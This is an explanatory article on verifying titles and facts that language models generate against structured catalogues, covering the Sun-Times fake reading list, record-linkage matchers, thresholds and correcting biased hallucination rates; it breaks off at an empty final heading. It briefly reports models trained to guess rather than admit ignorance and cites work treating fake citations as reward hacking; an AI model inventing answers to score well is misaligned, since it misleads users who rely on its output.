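# Checking titles and facts generated by language models against a structured catalogue

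## What is checked, and against what?

When people ask language models for films, books, products, papers or software packages, some of the answers name things that do not exist. Researchers use the term hallucination for generated content that is fluent and plausible but false, such as an invented title or a real film with the wrong director. One safeguard is a catalogue check, which compares each generated title or fact with a catalogue, a structured dataset with one record per item and named fields such as title, author, year and price. The check blocks or corrects whatever fails before a user sees the output.

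In May 2025, two American newspapers did not check AI-generated book titles against a catalogue. One of them, the Chicago Sun-Times, printed a summer reading list on Sunday 18 May with the titles, authors and descriptions of 15 books. Ten of the books do not exist, according to CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*. The authors are all real, but Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, which headed the list, and Andy Weir never wrote *The Last Algorithm*. Min Jin Lee said on X that she had not written a novel called *Nightshade Market* and was not going to. The five real books, including *Atonement* and *Dandelion Wine*, came at the end.

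Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer behind the list, had used AI for his research and did not double-check the results. He was working for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicator with a policy against creating material with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the supplement on 15 May, three days before the Sun-Times. Popverse's *Sadly, you will never be able to read* quotes the Sun-Times' explanation that its circulation department had licensed the section and the editorial team did not review it. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a vice president of the paper's owner says the company assumed that somebody had edited the insert because it came from a newspaper publisher. Fifteen searches in a large library catalogue would have exposed the list at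 any stage. Miller (2025), in *Sun-Times in AI flap*, reproduces the paper's promise to hold licensed material to its own editorial standards, which means more human reading but not necessarily any lookup.

Even the count of ten depends on what one looks up. The list attributes *Migrations* to Maggie O'Farrell, but Charlotte McConaghy wrote a real novel of that name, as Schmidt points out in *The Curious Case of the AI-Generated Summer Reading Roundup*. The error would show up only in a search for the title and author together.

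### Why invented titles look real

In its first and longest phase of training, a model is fitted to the statistics of an enormous body of text. That teaches it what an Andy Weir title sounds like. Whether Weir wrote a particular book is a more arbitrary sort of fact, and no pattern in other books supplies it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem. Let err be the share of a model's output that is false, and let err_iiv be the share of mistakes the same model would make as a yes/no judge of whether a statement is valid, on a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. Then

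err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Far more plausible books have gone unwritten than written, so for titles the ratio ought to be small, and a model that cannot tell real titles from invented ones will produce invented ones. One consequence concerns rare facts: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

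Later training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them trains it to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or year right.

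A famous author's name may make a model more likely to invent an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default leads the model to decline a question for lack of information, and features for familiar names that suppress this default. If the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else relevant, these features can still suppress the default, and the model then invents an answer. That would fit a reading list on which every author was real, though Anthropic's examples were a basketball player and a person unknown to the model, not novelists.

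The inventions also tend to consist of real parts. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. It returned a 2010 article that does not exist, with a real journal, an author list that included the surnames of real researchers, and a title much like that of a real paper. Someone who checked the journal and the surnames separately could have found support for each, so a check has to find the parts together in one record.

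### In the catalogue, absent from it, or not real

Suppose a bookshop's website uses a language model to suggest books. The model suggests *Atonement*, which the shop stocks, *Dandelion Wine*, a real book it doesn't stock, and *Nightshade Market*, which doesn't exist. The shop needs titles it can sell, so it should check the suggestions against its own catalogue and reject the last two. A newspaper checking that the books on a reading list exist should accept *Dandelion Wine*, but would wrongly reject it if it used the shop's catalogue.

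Research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest items to users, mostly checks whether a title is in a catalogue, but often words the result as if it had checked whether the title exists at all. *Beyond Utility* (2024) labels every generated title that fails to match its item set "imaginary", on the reasonable ground that a system cannot in practice recommend such items. *SRBench* (2026) likewise defines hallucinations as predicted items missing from the ground-truth set. *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) uses more careful wording. Its measure, OOD@k, is the fraction of the top k items that fall outside the domain catalogue, or more plainly, the "out-of-catalogue rate".

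The difference between an item missing from the catalogue and an invented one matters most where the catalogue covers only part of the world. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports OOD@10 as a hallucination rate for three catalogues. One is the Yelp Open Dataset, which lists 150,346 businesses by name and city, heavily concentrated in certain regions. If a model recommends a real restaurant in a city the dataset doesn't cover, this measure counts it as a hallucination. Leaving aside mistakes in matching titles to records, an out-of-catalogue rate is therefore at best an upper bound on the rate of invention.

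The share of generated titles that don't match the catalogue is a ceiling on the share that are invented. The gap between the two depends on coverage, the share of real items of the relevant kind that the catalogue holds. For example, if 90 of 100 generated book titles are real and the catalogue has 80% coverage, 72 titles match and 28 do not, assuming the model names catalogued and uncatalogued books in proportion to their numbers. Those 28 are 10 invented titles and 18 real books missing from the catalogue.

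A truth check therefore has to show that something does not exist, which is laborious. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed questions to which no correct citation exists, and so had to confirm that the works in question did not exist. Naboulsi ran a fuzzy title search for each candidate in Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed, which cover scholarly works, and in CourtListener, which covers American court opinions. Any partial match ruled the candidate out. A second test discarded candidates whose meaning was too close to that of any of the top five search results. Naboulsi calls deciding whether a reference points to anything "an open-world lookup", since there is no complete list of the published literature.

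The same experiment has a group of "obscure-but-real" works, which are easy to mistake for works that don't exist. They have between 2 and 49 citations, few enough that a model has probably not memorised them. They belong to the long tail, the many items that training text seldom mentions. A database can still hold a full record of each, which makes a catalogue useful where the model's memory is weak.

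### Existence, availability, facts and fit

Someone checking a recommendation might want to know whether the item exists, whether it is available here, whether the stated facts about it are right, or whether it suits the request. A catalogue helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

A match in a well-kept catalogue is good evidence that a title exists, but the strength of a failed match as evidence that it doesn't depends on the catalogue's coverage. Checking whether a title is available requires a catalogue that records availability. A shop's current stock list is enough to check availability at that shop, whereas a film database may list a film that no streaming service carries.

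Facts can be checked where the catalogue has a field for them, and details such as author, director or year of release are easy to compare. The reading list's description of *Nightshade Market* as a "riveting tale" can't be checked, because no book database has a field for that. Plot summaries can often be checked in part, since many catalogues hold some descriptive text, but rarely enough to confirm every detail.

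Invented items and false facts about real ones need separate handling because they call for different repairs. An invented restaurant has to be removed, while a real one with the wrong address needs only the address from its record. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fictional items from false knowledge about items. *RecRM-Bench* (2026)
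combines them in a single category, "item hallucination", which covers fake merchants and products as well as attributes that conflict with a real merchant's information. In its database, 3,066 entries carry that label.

A catalogue mostly can't be used to check whether a book fits the request. The five real books on the Sun-Times list were credited to their correct authors and would have passed a lookup of title and author. CBS News remarked that none of them was new, though one might expect new books on a summer list. The printed descriptions dated *Bonjour Tristesse* to 1954 and *Dandelion Wine* to 1957. If the request had specified books published in 2025, checking the year would have ruled out all five, but a database has no field to compare with a request for something good to read on a beach.

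Human approval cannot replace fact-checking either, because a persuasive reason to watch a film can include a wrong fact about it. *HELM* (2026), an evaluation framework for recommenders built on language models, reports a gap between experts' ratings of the models' explanations and the accuracy of those explanations under automated verification.

### The catalogues in use

The sizes in the table are those of the three datasets in Ravikumar's audit. The last column matters most for a truth check.

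| Kind | Example | What a record describes | What a missing record may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | MovieLens-25M (62,423 films) | A film, by title and year | The film is newer than the dataset, or little known |
| Books | A shared library catalogue such as WorldCat | An edition, with author, publisher and date | The book is self-published or very recent |
| Products | Amazon Reviews 2023, Toys & Games (890,874 titles) | A product listing | The product is on sale somewhere else |
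| Local businesses | Yelp Open Dataset (150,346 businesses) | A business, by name and city | The business is in another region |
| Scholarly works | Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed | A publication, with authors, venue and year | The work is unregistered, or outside the database's field |
| Software packages | PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript | A package name and its versions | The ordinary install command will fail |
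| Subject headings | Library of Congress Subject Headings | An approved term for a topic | The term is unapproved, though the topic may be real |

Existence and availability come closest to being the same thing in package registries. A package can be on a private server, but a programmer who types the usual command can install it only if its name is in the public registry. Subject headings, the standard terms under which librarians file books, differ because a phrase is a heading only if it is on the list. A model can generate a sensible description of a book's topic that fails the check because cataloguers use other words for it.

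A name alone does not reliably identify a catalogue record. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation*, argue that recommenders need unique identifiers to guarantee that the items they recommend exist, and that ordinary names can be too vague, as with "Apple", which is both a fruit and a company. Catalogues avoid this ambiguity by using ISBNs, DOIs and product numbers. But a model usually supplies a title, so a matching rule has to determine which record, if any, the title refers to.

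### Before, during and after generation

Grounding means tying a model's output to records in an external source. It can happen at three points, and the methods that Wang and colleagues survey cover all three.

Before generation, a system can put records into the prompt, either a list of permitted items or the results of a database search. The model can still write a title that is not on the list, and a large shop's full range will not fit in a prompt. Search results do not rule out hallucination either. Naboulsi cites earlier measurements that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which query a case-law database before they answer.

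Constrained decoding restricts the model, at each step of generation, to tokens (words or pieces of words) that continue the name of a catalogue item. A related approach gives every item a short code and trains the model to produce codes instead of titles. Both methods can keep invented items out of a list, but they don't constrain the text around it, so a model limited to real film titles can still name the wrong director.

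When checking happens after generation, the model writes without constraints and the system then compares the result with the catalogue. It can delete what fails, ask the model again, or substitute something. BIGRec, one of the systems in the survey, maps each generated title to the most similar real item, so every title ends up in the catalogue. In the bookshop, a suggestion of *Dandelion Wine* might become another Ray Bradbury novel, and the customer may be quite happy with it. In a list of references, the same repair would quietly replace a real paper missing from the database with a different paper.

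## How is a generated title matched to a catalogue entry?

A program matches a generated title to a catalogue record with a matcher, a rule or model that decides whether the two refer to the same item. For example, MovieLens, the film catalogue in Ravikumar's audit, lists David Fincher's thriller as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)", while a language model asked for dark crime films may write "Se7en". A person can see that these are the same film, but common matchers give different results for this pair.

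Database researchers call the problem of matching a title to a catalogue entry record linkage or entity matching. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a theory of it in 1969 that is still in use.

### From output to verdict

The system first has to find the titles in the output, which is easy if the prompt specifies a format. Eberhard, Ruprechter and Helic (2024), in *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders*, asked 38 models for ten films in JSON, a structured text format, with each film written as a title and year that a simple text pattern could then extract. Over 97% of the responses were valid JSON, but fewer than 40% of the smallest models' valid responses listed exactly ten films.

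Titles are harder to extract from ordinary prose. In *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to re-extract film titles from Reddit conversations that an earlier model had handled badly. The earlier model had split "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" into three films, missed *It* where the word could be read as a pronoun, and turned a mention of the comedian Redd Foxx into a film called *Red Fox*. GPT-4o did better, partly because of its knowledge of films. They also prompted it to correct errors and expand abbreviations. This helps with a user's request but is risky in a catalogue check, because the extractor could change an invented title into a similar real one before the check begins.

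The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that don't matter. *HGCRS* (2026), a conversational recommender, ignores case, strips accents and standardises spaces and punctuation. Film catalogues also need a rule for moved articles, because MovieLens lists *The Matrix* as "Matrix, The (1999)". Programmers may need to add these steps themselves, because their tools may not include them. RapidFuzz, a Python library for comparing strings, stopped preprocessing them by default in version 3.0, released in April 2023. Without preprocessing, "Se7en)" and "Se7en" are treated as different words because of the closing bracket.

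The records need preparing too. The MovieLens entry for *Seven* has two names and a year in one string. If the system splits it into "Seven", "Se7en" and 1995, the model's answer, "Se7en", matches the second name exactly without a more complex rule. Eberhard and colleagues similarly retrieved each film's IMDb titles in all available languages, so that "A Prophet" would match "Un prophète". After that, adding a looser matching rule made no significant difference to their results. Most shops don't have a list of alternative names for their products.

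Comparing each generated title with every record would be slow in a catalogue of 890,874 toys, so the system first retrieves a short list of candidates. These are usually records that share rare words with the title or have a similar spelling. Rare words work well for "Se7en", which appears in hardly any other title. Ravikumar's matcher receives eight candidates, found using both methods. In *Match, Compare, or Select?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrieved ten candidates per record on eight datasets, and the lists included between 87% and almost 100% of the true matches. If the right record is missing from the list, later steps cannot recover it, and a correct title fails the check.

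The matcher then scores the candidates. *Evaluation on Entity Matching in Recommender Systems* (Huang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a function that takes a title and a list of candidates and returns either a catalogue entry or NIL, meaning that nothing matches. The matcher gives each pair of title and candidate a score *s* and accepts the pair if *s* ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

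A useful verdict includes the matched record's identifier, so that later checks of the director or price can use that record. A title may match more than one record. When Huang and colleagues had annotators link film titles from Reddit to Amazon listings, films with at least one match had 5.8 on average. "Prisoners (2013)" matched both "Prisoners (Blu-ray+DVD)" and "Prisoners [DVD] (2013)". Any matching listing is enough to show that the film exists, but quoting a price requires the right one.

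### Comparing characters and words

Exact match accepts a pair only if the normalised strings are identical. It rarely accepts an invented title, but it rejects many real ones. In Ravikumar's sample, it matched only about half of the titles that a human annotator had found in the catalogue.

Edit distance is the minimum number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. "Se7en" is one change from "Seven" but 17 from the full MovieLens entry. *HGCRS* allows at most one change, counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one, and discards ties between different items. This catches many typing errors, but *Alien* and *Aliens* are also one change apart, so if the catalogue holds only *Alien*, the rule will accept *Aliens* as a misspelling of it.

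Ratcliff/Obershelp similarity finds the longest block of characters that two strings share, then repeats the search on either side of it. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matched characters and *T* is the combined length of the strings. "Se7en" and "Seven" share "se" and "en", which gives 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8. This is below the 0.9 threshold that Eberhard and colleagues used for their looser rule.

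Token-sort puts the words of each string in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Matrix, The" and "The Matrix" get a perfect score once the comma is removed. RapidFuzz then counts the insertions and deletions relative to the strings' combined length, so extra words lower the score. "Se7en" scores 37 out of 100 against its MovieLens entry because the entry also contains "a.k.a.", a second name and the year.

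Token-set matching ignores most extra words. In the source code of Abydos, another Python library, the method joins the words that both titles share into one string, then makes two longer strings by adding each title's leftover words to it. It compares the three strings with one another and keeps the highest score. "Se7en" has no leftover words because its only word is also in the MovieLens entry, so its longer string is the same as the shared one and the pair scores 100.

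The same arithmetic produces false acceptances. Suppose a model invents a film called *Her Winter Beyond the Silent Harbour*, and the catalogue holds Spike Jonze's *Her*. The only word the titles share is "her", which is the whole of the real title. Comparing the shared string with the real title therefore means comparing "her" with "her", which gives a score of 100 regardless of the five other words in the invented title.

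This table shows the scores for both examples and two others, calculated after putting the titles in lower case and removing punctuation. All scores except the edit distances are out of 100.

| Generated title and record | Same item? | Edit distance | Ratcliff/Obershelp | Token-sort | Token-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Se7en" and "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)" | Yes | 17 | 37 | 37 | 100 |
| "Se7en" and "Seven" | Yes | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
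| "Toy Story 2" and "Toy Story 3" | No | 1 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| "Her Winter Beyond the Silent Harbour" and "Her" | No | 33 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

These are hard cases, and with a threshold of 90 each of the three similarity scores gets three of the four wrong, partly because a wrong character matters less to the score in a longer title. One wrong character lowers the score of a five-letter title by 20 points, but a wrong digit in "Toy Story 2" lowers it by only 9, although the digit identifies the film. Token-set has the same weakness with whole words. In RapidFuzz's own documentation, "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" scores 92 against the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog".

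A year in the record's title happens to protect against the *Her* error. If the entry reads "Her (2013)", it contains a word that the generated title lacks, and the token-set score drops to 55. Product listings rarely include a year. Ravikumar describes the same failure with truncated catalogue entries, which match any longer title that contains their words. A larger catalogue makes the problem worse, since it probably holds more one- and two-word entries.

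### Embeddings and language models

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can link titles that share few characters, such as a translation and its original, but they also link titles that are merely related. Huang and colleagues found that embedding search had high recall (it found most of the true matches) but low precision (many of the matches it reported were wrong). The embedding of "Se7en" would probably be close to that of its own record, and perhaps to that of *Seven Samurai* too. An invented title also has a nearest record in the catalogue, which may be quite close because models invent titles that sound like real ones. Combining embeddings with three measures of spelling and word overlap worked much better than embedding search alone.

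A language model can also do the matching. Using it to check another model's output isn't circular, because it doesn't have to remember which films exist. In Ravikumar's matcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the generated title and eight catalogue entries, and is instructed to return the number of the entry that denotes the same item, or zero if none does. For "Se7en", the "a.k.a." in the MovieLens entry is enough to identify the match.

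Wang, Chen and colleagues compared choosing from the whole list with asking a yes-or-no question about each candidate and with repeatedly asking which of two candidates matches better. Choosing from the whole list takes only one call to the model. It also shows similar records together, so the model is more likely to notice that "Cruzer Glide" and "Cruzer Force" are different flash drives. The list needs a "none of the above" option, because otherwise the model has to choose a record even for an invented title.

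That option doesn't fully solve the problem. *CaRL-EM* (2026) tested the pipeline that Wang and colleagues had built on this method. The pipeline's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, was 86 for records that had a true match and 61 for those that had none. A catalogue check for hallucinations is meant to catch the second kind, so a matcher that does well on ordinary linkage tasks may still let invented titles through. *CaRL-EM* raised the second score to 68 by adding a small controller that triggers further comparisons when the evidence is weak.

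A model can also choose the wrong record when the right one is on the list. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy varied significantly with the right record's position. The position of the "none" option seems to matter less. *LELA* (2026) tried placing it first, last and at random, and found only marginal differences. *Select, Don't Train* (2026) describes a model that chose the general entry for football's Asian Cup when the correct entry, for the 1996 tournament, was also on the list. A similar error in a film catalogue would be choosing a famous original when the correct answer is its obscure remake.

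Language models can also give too little weight to codes. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a language model with a simple word-overlap rule on 2,194 pairs of product listings. The two performed almost equally well overall, but the rule alone was right on 67 pairs and the model alone on 64. The model did better when two listings described the same product in different words, while the rule did better when they shared an exact model number but little else. A shop could reasonably use a rule for the codes and a model for the descriptions.

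### Adding a year or an author

Many items share a title, but a second field can tell them apart. Eberhard and colleagues required both the title and the year to match exactly, which would separate the 1994 and 2019 films of *Little Women*. A creator's name does the same for books, and checking it would have caught the error about *Migrations* on the Sun-Times list.

A strict rule on two fields also rejects a real film that the model has dated a year too early. Fellegi and Sunter's approach is to treat each field as evidence and add it up. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, the guide to a record-linkage program, sets out the calculation. For each field, *m* is the probability that it agrees when two records denote the same item, and *u* is the probability that it agrees when they don't. A field that agrees adds a match weight of

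log₂(*m*/*u*)

and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. A low *m* reflects errors in the data, and a high *u* means that coincidences are common.

Suppose a model names a film and its year, and one of the 62,423 films in MovieLens agrees on both. The following values are made up but plausible:

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
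|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.9 | 0.0001 | +13.1 | −3.3 |
| Year | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −4.3 |

The calculation also needs a starting weight, since any one record is very unlikely to be the right one. If exactly one film in the catalogue is the right one, the starting weight is log₂(1/62,422), or −15.9. Adding 13.1 for the title and 5.6 for the year gives 2.8. A total weight *M* converts to a probability of 2^*M*/(1 + 2^*M*), which here is 87%. Without the year, the probability would be 13%, because at this value of *u* about six other films would agree on the title by chance. If the year disagreed, the probability would be below 1%.

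The starting weight also depends on how often the model invents titles. If half of its titles are invented, the starting chance that any given record is the right one halves, and the same agreement on title and year raises it to 77% instead of 87%.

The method assumes that fields agree or disagree independently. Generated text fits this assumption poorly, because an invented item, like the paper in Niimi's experiment, tends to have several plausible details at once. Values of *u* estimated from random pairs of records would therefore understate how often such a fake resembles a catalogue entry. Labelled examples of generated titles would give better estimates. Some systems learn the weights directly. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), for example, describes a matcher for sanctions lists that combines 18 measures of names, dates, identifiers and personal details.

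### Looking up an identifier

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Items and Language*, observe that numeric identifiers distinguish items but carry no meaning, while titles are meaningful but share many common words. A check can use both if the model supplies an identifier, such as a DOI for a paper or an ISBN for a book. The system looks up the identifier and compares the title in the record with the model's title.

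An invented identifier seldom passes this test, because identifiers bear little or no relation to the names of items and a model can seldom work them out from titles. An invented title has no identifier, so any number the model attaches to it either matches no record or belongs to something else. Even for a real film, a randomly chosen MovieLens identifier would be right only once in 62,423 tries. Models don't guess at random, though, and may reproduce the real DOI of a different paper on the same subject. Checking only that the DOI exists would then let an invented reference through.

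The comparison of titles can be fairly lenient here because it involves only one record. The system has not searched the other 62,422 entries, so a short title such as *Her* is unlikely to match by accident.

A wrong identifier is much weaker evidence against a match than a right one is for it. Splink gives a perfect identifier an *m* of 1 and a *u* of 0, so both agreement and disagreement are conclusive. But a model may give a real paper's title with the wrong DOI. If it gets the DOI right for only 30% of real papers, agreement is still close to conclusive, while disagreement has a weight of about log₂(0.7), or −0.5, which hardly changes the probability. When an identifier fails, the system should therefore mark it as wrong and search by title before rejecting the item.

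### Where to set the threshold

A higher similarity threshold reduces false acceptances (wrong titles that pass) but increases false rejections (correct titles that fail). Without a threshold, the check matches every generated title to its nearest catalogue entry, so no title can fail.

The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a bookshop's check wrongly rejects one of 20 suggestions, the customer sees the other 19 and never notices. A false acceptance could put an invented title on the page with a link to some other book, so the threshold should be high. A tool that flags suspicious references in a student's essay should set a lower threshold or send doubtful cases to a person, because a false rejection may lead to an accusation of fabrication. IWeb's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, a guide to software that finds duplicate records, allows for doubtful cases by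 using three verdicts: match, non-match and unsure. In effect there are two thresholds, and the *Little Women* or *Toy Story* cases can fall between them.

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, as Huang and colleagues did for embedding search. F1 doesn't account for how much harm a false match or a missed match does. It also depends on the share of test pairs that are true matches, which may be very different from the share of real titles in a model's output.

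A language model that picks from a list provides no score to compare with a threshold, and Wang and colleagues note that many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers. One can ask the same question several times and count the answers, at extra cost, but the resulting score may depend on how the question presents the records. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested this on company records. Giving a model sixteen verified records of a company instead of one made it more likely to accept a different company with a similar name. Across six open models, the rate of these false matches rose by at least 13.5 percentage points and at most 32.3. For two Claude models, the increases were 22 and 24 points. A shop that gives its model every edition of a film together might see the same effect. The paper recommends using labelled data to set a threshold that achieves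 the precision the application requires.

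## How much error does the matching rule add?

An out-of-catalogue rate is calculated from a matcher's results, so it includes the matcher's mistakes as well as the language model's. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) describes an early example. Simple pattern matching made ChatGPT's results look promising, but the conclusions were wrong, partly because the method didn't recognise different versions of the same title.

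To measure the matching rule's mistakes, a person has to judge the same titles. Ravikumar did this in August 2026 with films, businesses and toys that four language models had recommended.

### 201 titles labelled by hand

Ravikumar drew 205 titles from a pool of 1,200 recommendations, compared each with eight catalogue entries, and marked the entry for the same item, if there was one. Ravikumar left four titles undecided. Of the other 201 titles, 129 were in the catalogue and 72 were not.

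An earlier round of labels was thrown away because the eight entries shown to the annotator came from the matcher under test. When the matcher missed the right entry, the annotator never saw it either, so the matcher appeared to find every match in the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. In the second round, the entries came from a separate index. That index can also miss the right entry, which makes the label wrong.

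Six matchers then classified the 201 titles from the same eight entries. Two are baselines, one that accepts every title and one that requires an exact match. The "surface-form rules" are another set of rules that compare only the wording of titles, and the language model is Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, precision is the share of accepted titles that were in the catalogue, and recall is the share of in-catalogue titles that were accepted. Net bias is the matcher's in-catalogue rate minus the annotator's rate for the same titles. A net bias of +0.144 means that the matcher's rate is 14.4 percentage points too high, which makes hallucination look rarer than it is.

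| Matcher | F1 | Precision | Recall | Net bias, all | Net bias, Amazon toys | Net bias, Yelp | Net bias, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every title | 0.782 | 0.642 | 1.000 | +0.358 | +0.526 | +0.350 | +0.070 |
| Exact match | 0.656 | 0.970 | 0.496 | −0.313 | −0.423 | −0.188 | −0.349 |
| Token-set, threshold 90 | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.953 | +0.144 | +0.282 | +0.050 | +0.070 |
| Token-sort, threshold 90 | 0.755 | 0.964 | 0.620 | −0.229 | −0.372 | −0.175 | −0.070 |
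| Surface-form rules | 0.785 | 0.988 | 0.651 | −0.219 | −0.372 | −0.163 | −0.047 |
| Language model | 0.904 | 0.934 | 0.876 | −0.040 | −0.013 | −0.075 | −0.023 |

For the toys, the share counted as not found depends heavily on the matching rule. The annotator could not find 41 of the 78 toys (53%). With the same titles and candidate entries, token-set matching would have put the share at 24% and token-sort matching at 90%.

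Token-set matching is even more permissive when run over a whole catalogue, which is how researchers normally use it. Over all 890,874 entries, it classified 93.8% of the toys as being in the catalogue. The annotator's figure was 48.9%, after Ravikumar weighted the sample to represent the full pool. A researcher using this common rule would therefore have reported an out-of-catalogue rate of about 6%, compared with the annotator's 51%.

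Ravikumar used the language model as the matcher for the rest of the audit, where its 18,833 verdicts cost about $12. On Yelp, token-set matching had a slightly higher F1 (0.944 against 0.939) and a smaller net bias. But the language model's worst net bias in any catalogue was 0.075, while each of the other five matchers was off by at least 0.282 on the toy catalogue.

### Why F1 is a poor guide

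Researchers usually choose a matcher by its F1, which can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct acceptances, FP the number of false acceptances and FN the number of false rejections. The formula adds the two kinds of mistake together. In a rate they cancel, because each false acceptance raises the in-catalogue count by one and each false rejection lowers it by one. As Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, puts it, accuracy in classifying items depends on the sum of the two numbers, while accuracy in estimating a rate depends on the difference.

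Suppose two matchers each make 24 mistakes on the 201 titles. The first makes 12 false acceptances and 12 false rejections, which cancel out, so its reported in-catalogue rate is exactly right. Its F1 is 0.907. The second makes 24 false acceptances and no false rejections, so it overstates the rate by 12 percentage points, even though its F1 is higher, at 0.915.

F1 also ignores correct rejections, although the check is meant to find titles that should fail. Accepting every title gets an F1 of 0.782, higher than token-sort matching, but would give every model a hallucination rate of zero.

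The precision and recall figures are enough to work out how many mistakes each matcher made:

| Matcher | False acceptances (of 72) | False rejections (of 129) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every title | 72 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact match | 2 | 65 | 0.73 |
| Token-set | 35 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Token-sort | 3 | 49 | 0.79 |
| Surface-form rules | 1 | 45 | 0.82 |
| Language model | 8 | 16 | 0.88 |

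Balanced accuracy averages the share of in-catalogue titles that the matcher accepts and the share of out-of-catalogue titles that it rejects. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge whose verdicts will be used to compare models. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked the models best, compared with 62% for F1. On Ravikumar's data, token-set matching has the second-highest F1 but does no better than exact matching on balanced accuracy.

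### What a low net bias can hide

The language model's 24 mistakes nearly cancel in the overall rate, but they still affect individual titles. On the toys it made 8 false acceptances and 9 false rejections, so its net bias was only −0.013 even though 17 of its 78 verdicts (22%) were wrong. A shop that used the model to block suggestions would have shown customers 8 of the 41 toys it didn't stock and hidden 9 of the 37 it did. Most of the mistakes involved numbered or sized versions of a product. The model's error rate was much lower for films (2%) and businesses (7.5%).

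The cancellation also depends on how many titles are really out of the catalogue. The errors cancelled on the toys because about half of the toys were missing from it. If a better recommender named only 10% of its toys from outside the catalogue and the error rates stayed the same, the matcher would have far more chances to reject a real toy than to accept a missing one, and it would report an out-of-catalogue rate of about 30%. A low net bias measured on one model's output therefore may not carry over to another's.

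These results all depend on the labels of one annotator, the paper's author. Nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed, though the toys probably left the most room for disagreement. The labelling form also showed the language model's verdict, which could have biased the annotator towards it. Ravikumar relabelled 59 titles with the verdict hidden and gave the same answer for 95% of them. But half of the candidate entries had also changed, so this can't show how much influence the verdict had.

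Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the matcher and one of the four recommenders, so it might also have favoured its own titles. Its net bias was almost identical for its own titles (−0.041) and the other recommenders' (−0.039). It was stricter with its own titles for toys, but the sample included only 14 of them.

### Correcting a reported rate

Anyone who knows the matcher's error rates can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (here, the share of out-of-catalogue titles that the matcher rejects).

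Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction in a few lines. The titles that a matcher accepts are a mixture of correct and false acceptances, so

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

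Across the three catalogues, token-set matching had a sensitivity of 0.953 and a specificity of about 0.514, having correctly rejected 37 of the 72 missing titles. Suppose that half of a model's titles are not in the catalogue. The matcher accepts 95.3% of the titles that are in it and 48.6% of those that aren't, or 72% of all titles. The reported out-of-catalogue rate is therefore 28% instead of 50%. The formula uses in-catalogue rates, so entering 0.72 gives the true in-catalogue rate, (0.72 + 0.514 − 1) / (0.953 + 0.514 − 1) = 0.50.

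The error doesn't always run in that direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction depends on the true rate. With these token-set figures, it changes at an out-of-catalogue rate of about 9%. Below that, the matcher makes hallucination look more common than it is, because false rejections outnumber false acceptances. Above it, the matcher makes hallucination look less common, and if every title were invented, it would flag only 51% of them.

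The matching rule also shrinks differences between models. Collot and colleagues show that a judge multiplies every true difference by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the formula. For token-set matching, J is 0.467, so a real gap of 20 percentage points between two models would appear as a gap of about 9.

### When the correction breaks down

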